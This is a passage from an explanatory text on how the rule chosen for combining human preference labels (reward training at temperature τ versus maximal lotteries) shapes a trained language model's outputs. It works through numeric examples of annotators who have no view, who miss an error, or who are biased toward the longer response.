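In the second row, dividing the score gap of 0.405 by τ = 0.1 gives 4.05, and e^4.05 is about 58, so the model writes a 58 times for every time it writes b. In the last row, the same calculation gives b about a thousand times for every a. With a penalty this weak, changing the definition can therefore reverse which response the model nearly always writes. With τ = 1, the model would only match the second column, so the definition would matter much less.

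In the third row, neither response has a majority, and every mixture of the two is a maximal lottery. A developer would have to break the tie another way.

The 0.33 also depends on the 40 people without a view, who might form one after learning about the error. If all 40 came to prefer b, only 20 of the 100 people would favour a, and after reward training the model would produce response a about one time in a million. An account based on roles and settings would give a separate figure for each setting, but the description of these 100 people doesn't include enough information to calculate any of them.

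A developer with single labels would see only the 0.60, and collecting more of them would just make that figure more precise. Asking each person twice would help a little. The firm supporters always repeat their answer and the others do so 62.5% of the time, so 85% of the repeated answers match overall. Saravanan and colleagues' formula then gives a persistent disagreement of 0.66. The true figure is 0.60 if we count people without a view as neutral, but their habit of choosing by length persists across answers, so it looks like a taste.

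An option to abstain would help more. If everyone without a view used it, the developer would see 30 answers for a, 30 for b and 40 abstentions. The developer could still use the abstentions in training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapted that training method to accept pairs explicitly labelled as ties. In translation and summarisation, adding such ties reduced performance with the standard method but not with the adapted one. But neither repeats nor abstentions would reveal that ten people had missed the error. To find them, the developer has to tell people about the error and ask again.

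### What a better voting rule can repair

A second group of 100 people might consist of 60 who firmly prefer a and 40 who firmly prefer b, all of whom know about the error. In both this group and the first 100, 60% of single labels favour a. A method that combines those labels gets the same input from both groups, so it must produce the same model. If that model always writes a, 40 people in the second group would rather have had b. In the first group, 30 people would have preferred b from the start. Once everyone there knew about the error, ten more would prefer b and only 20 would still prefer a.

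This is why Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check what labels mean before combining them. Replacing reward training with a maximal lottery would only raise the share of a from 98% to 100%. Robust lotteries wouldn't help either unless the developer had a record of who had no view or who had missed the error. The earlier finding that filtering annotators can flip majority verdicts on harm raises the same problem, because a voting rule can't determine which annotators to filter.

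Developers still have reason to think about aggregation early. In the colour example, each person's ranking is fixed and known, yet one method selects red and the other blue, so the difference can't come from measurement error. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that outcomes depend on both what the ballot asks and the rule for counting it. The rule also affects what the ballot has to ask. A maximal lottery needs only the direction and size of each majority, while maximising average value also requires evidence of how much people care.

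The choice of rule also determines how much a given error in the labels distorts the trained model. In a third group, 30 people prefer a, 40 prefer b, and 30 have no view but pick response a 60% of the time because it is longer. Response a gets 48% of the labels. Under the maximal lottery, the model always writes b, as it would if the people without a view had abstained. Under reward training with τ = 0.1, it writes response a 31% of the time, compared with 5% if they had abstained. If those 30 people instead pick response a 75% of the time, that response's share of the labels rises to 52.5%. The model then writes it 73% of the time under reward training and every time under the maximal lottery. The bias therefore has no effect under the maximal lottery unless it is large enough to change the majority, in which case it switches the model from always writing b to always writing a. A developer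 needs to know how strong the bias is before relying on either method.
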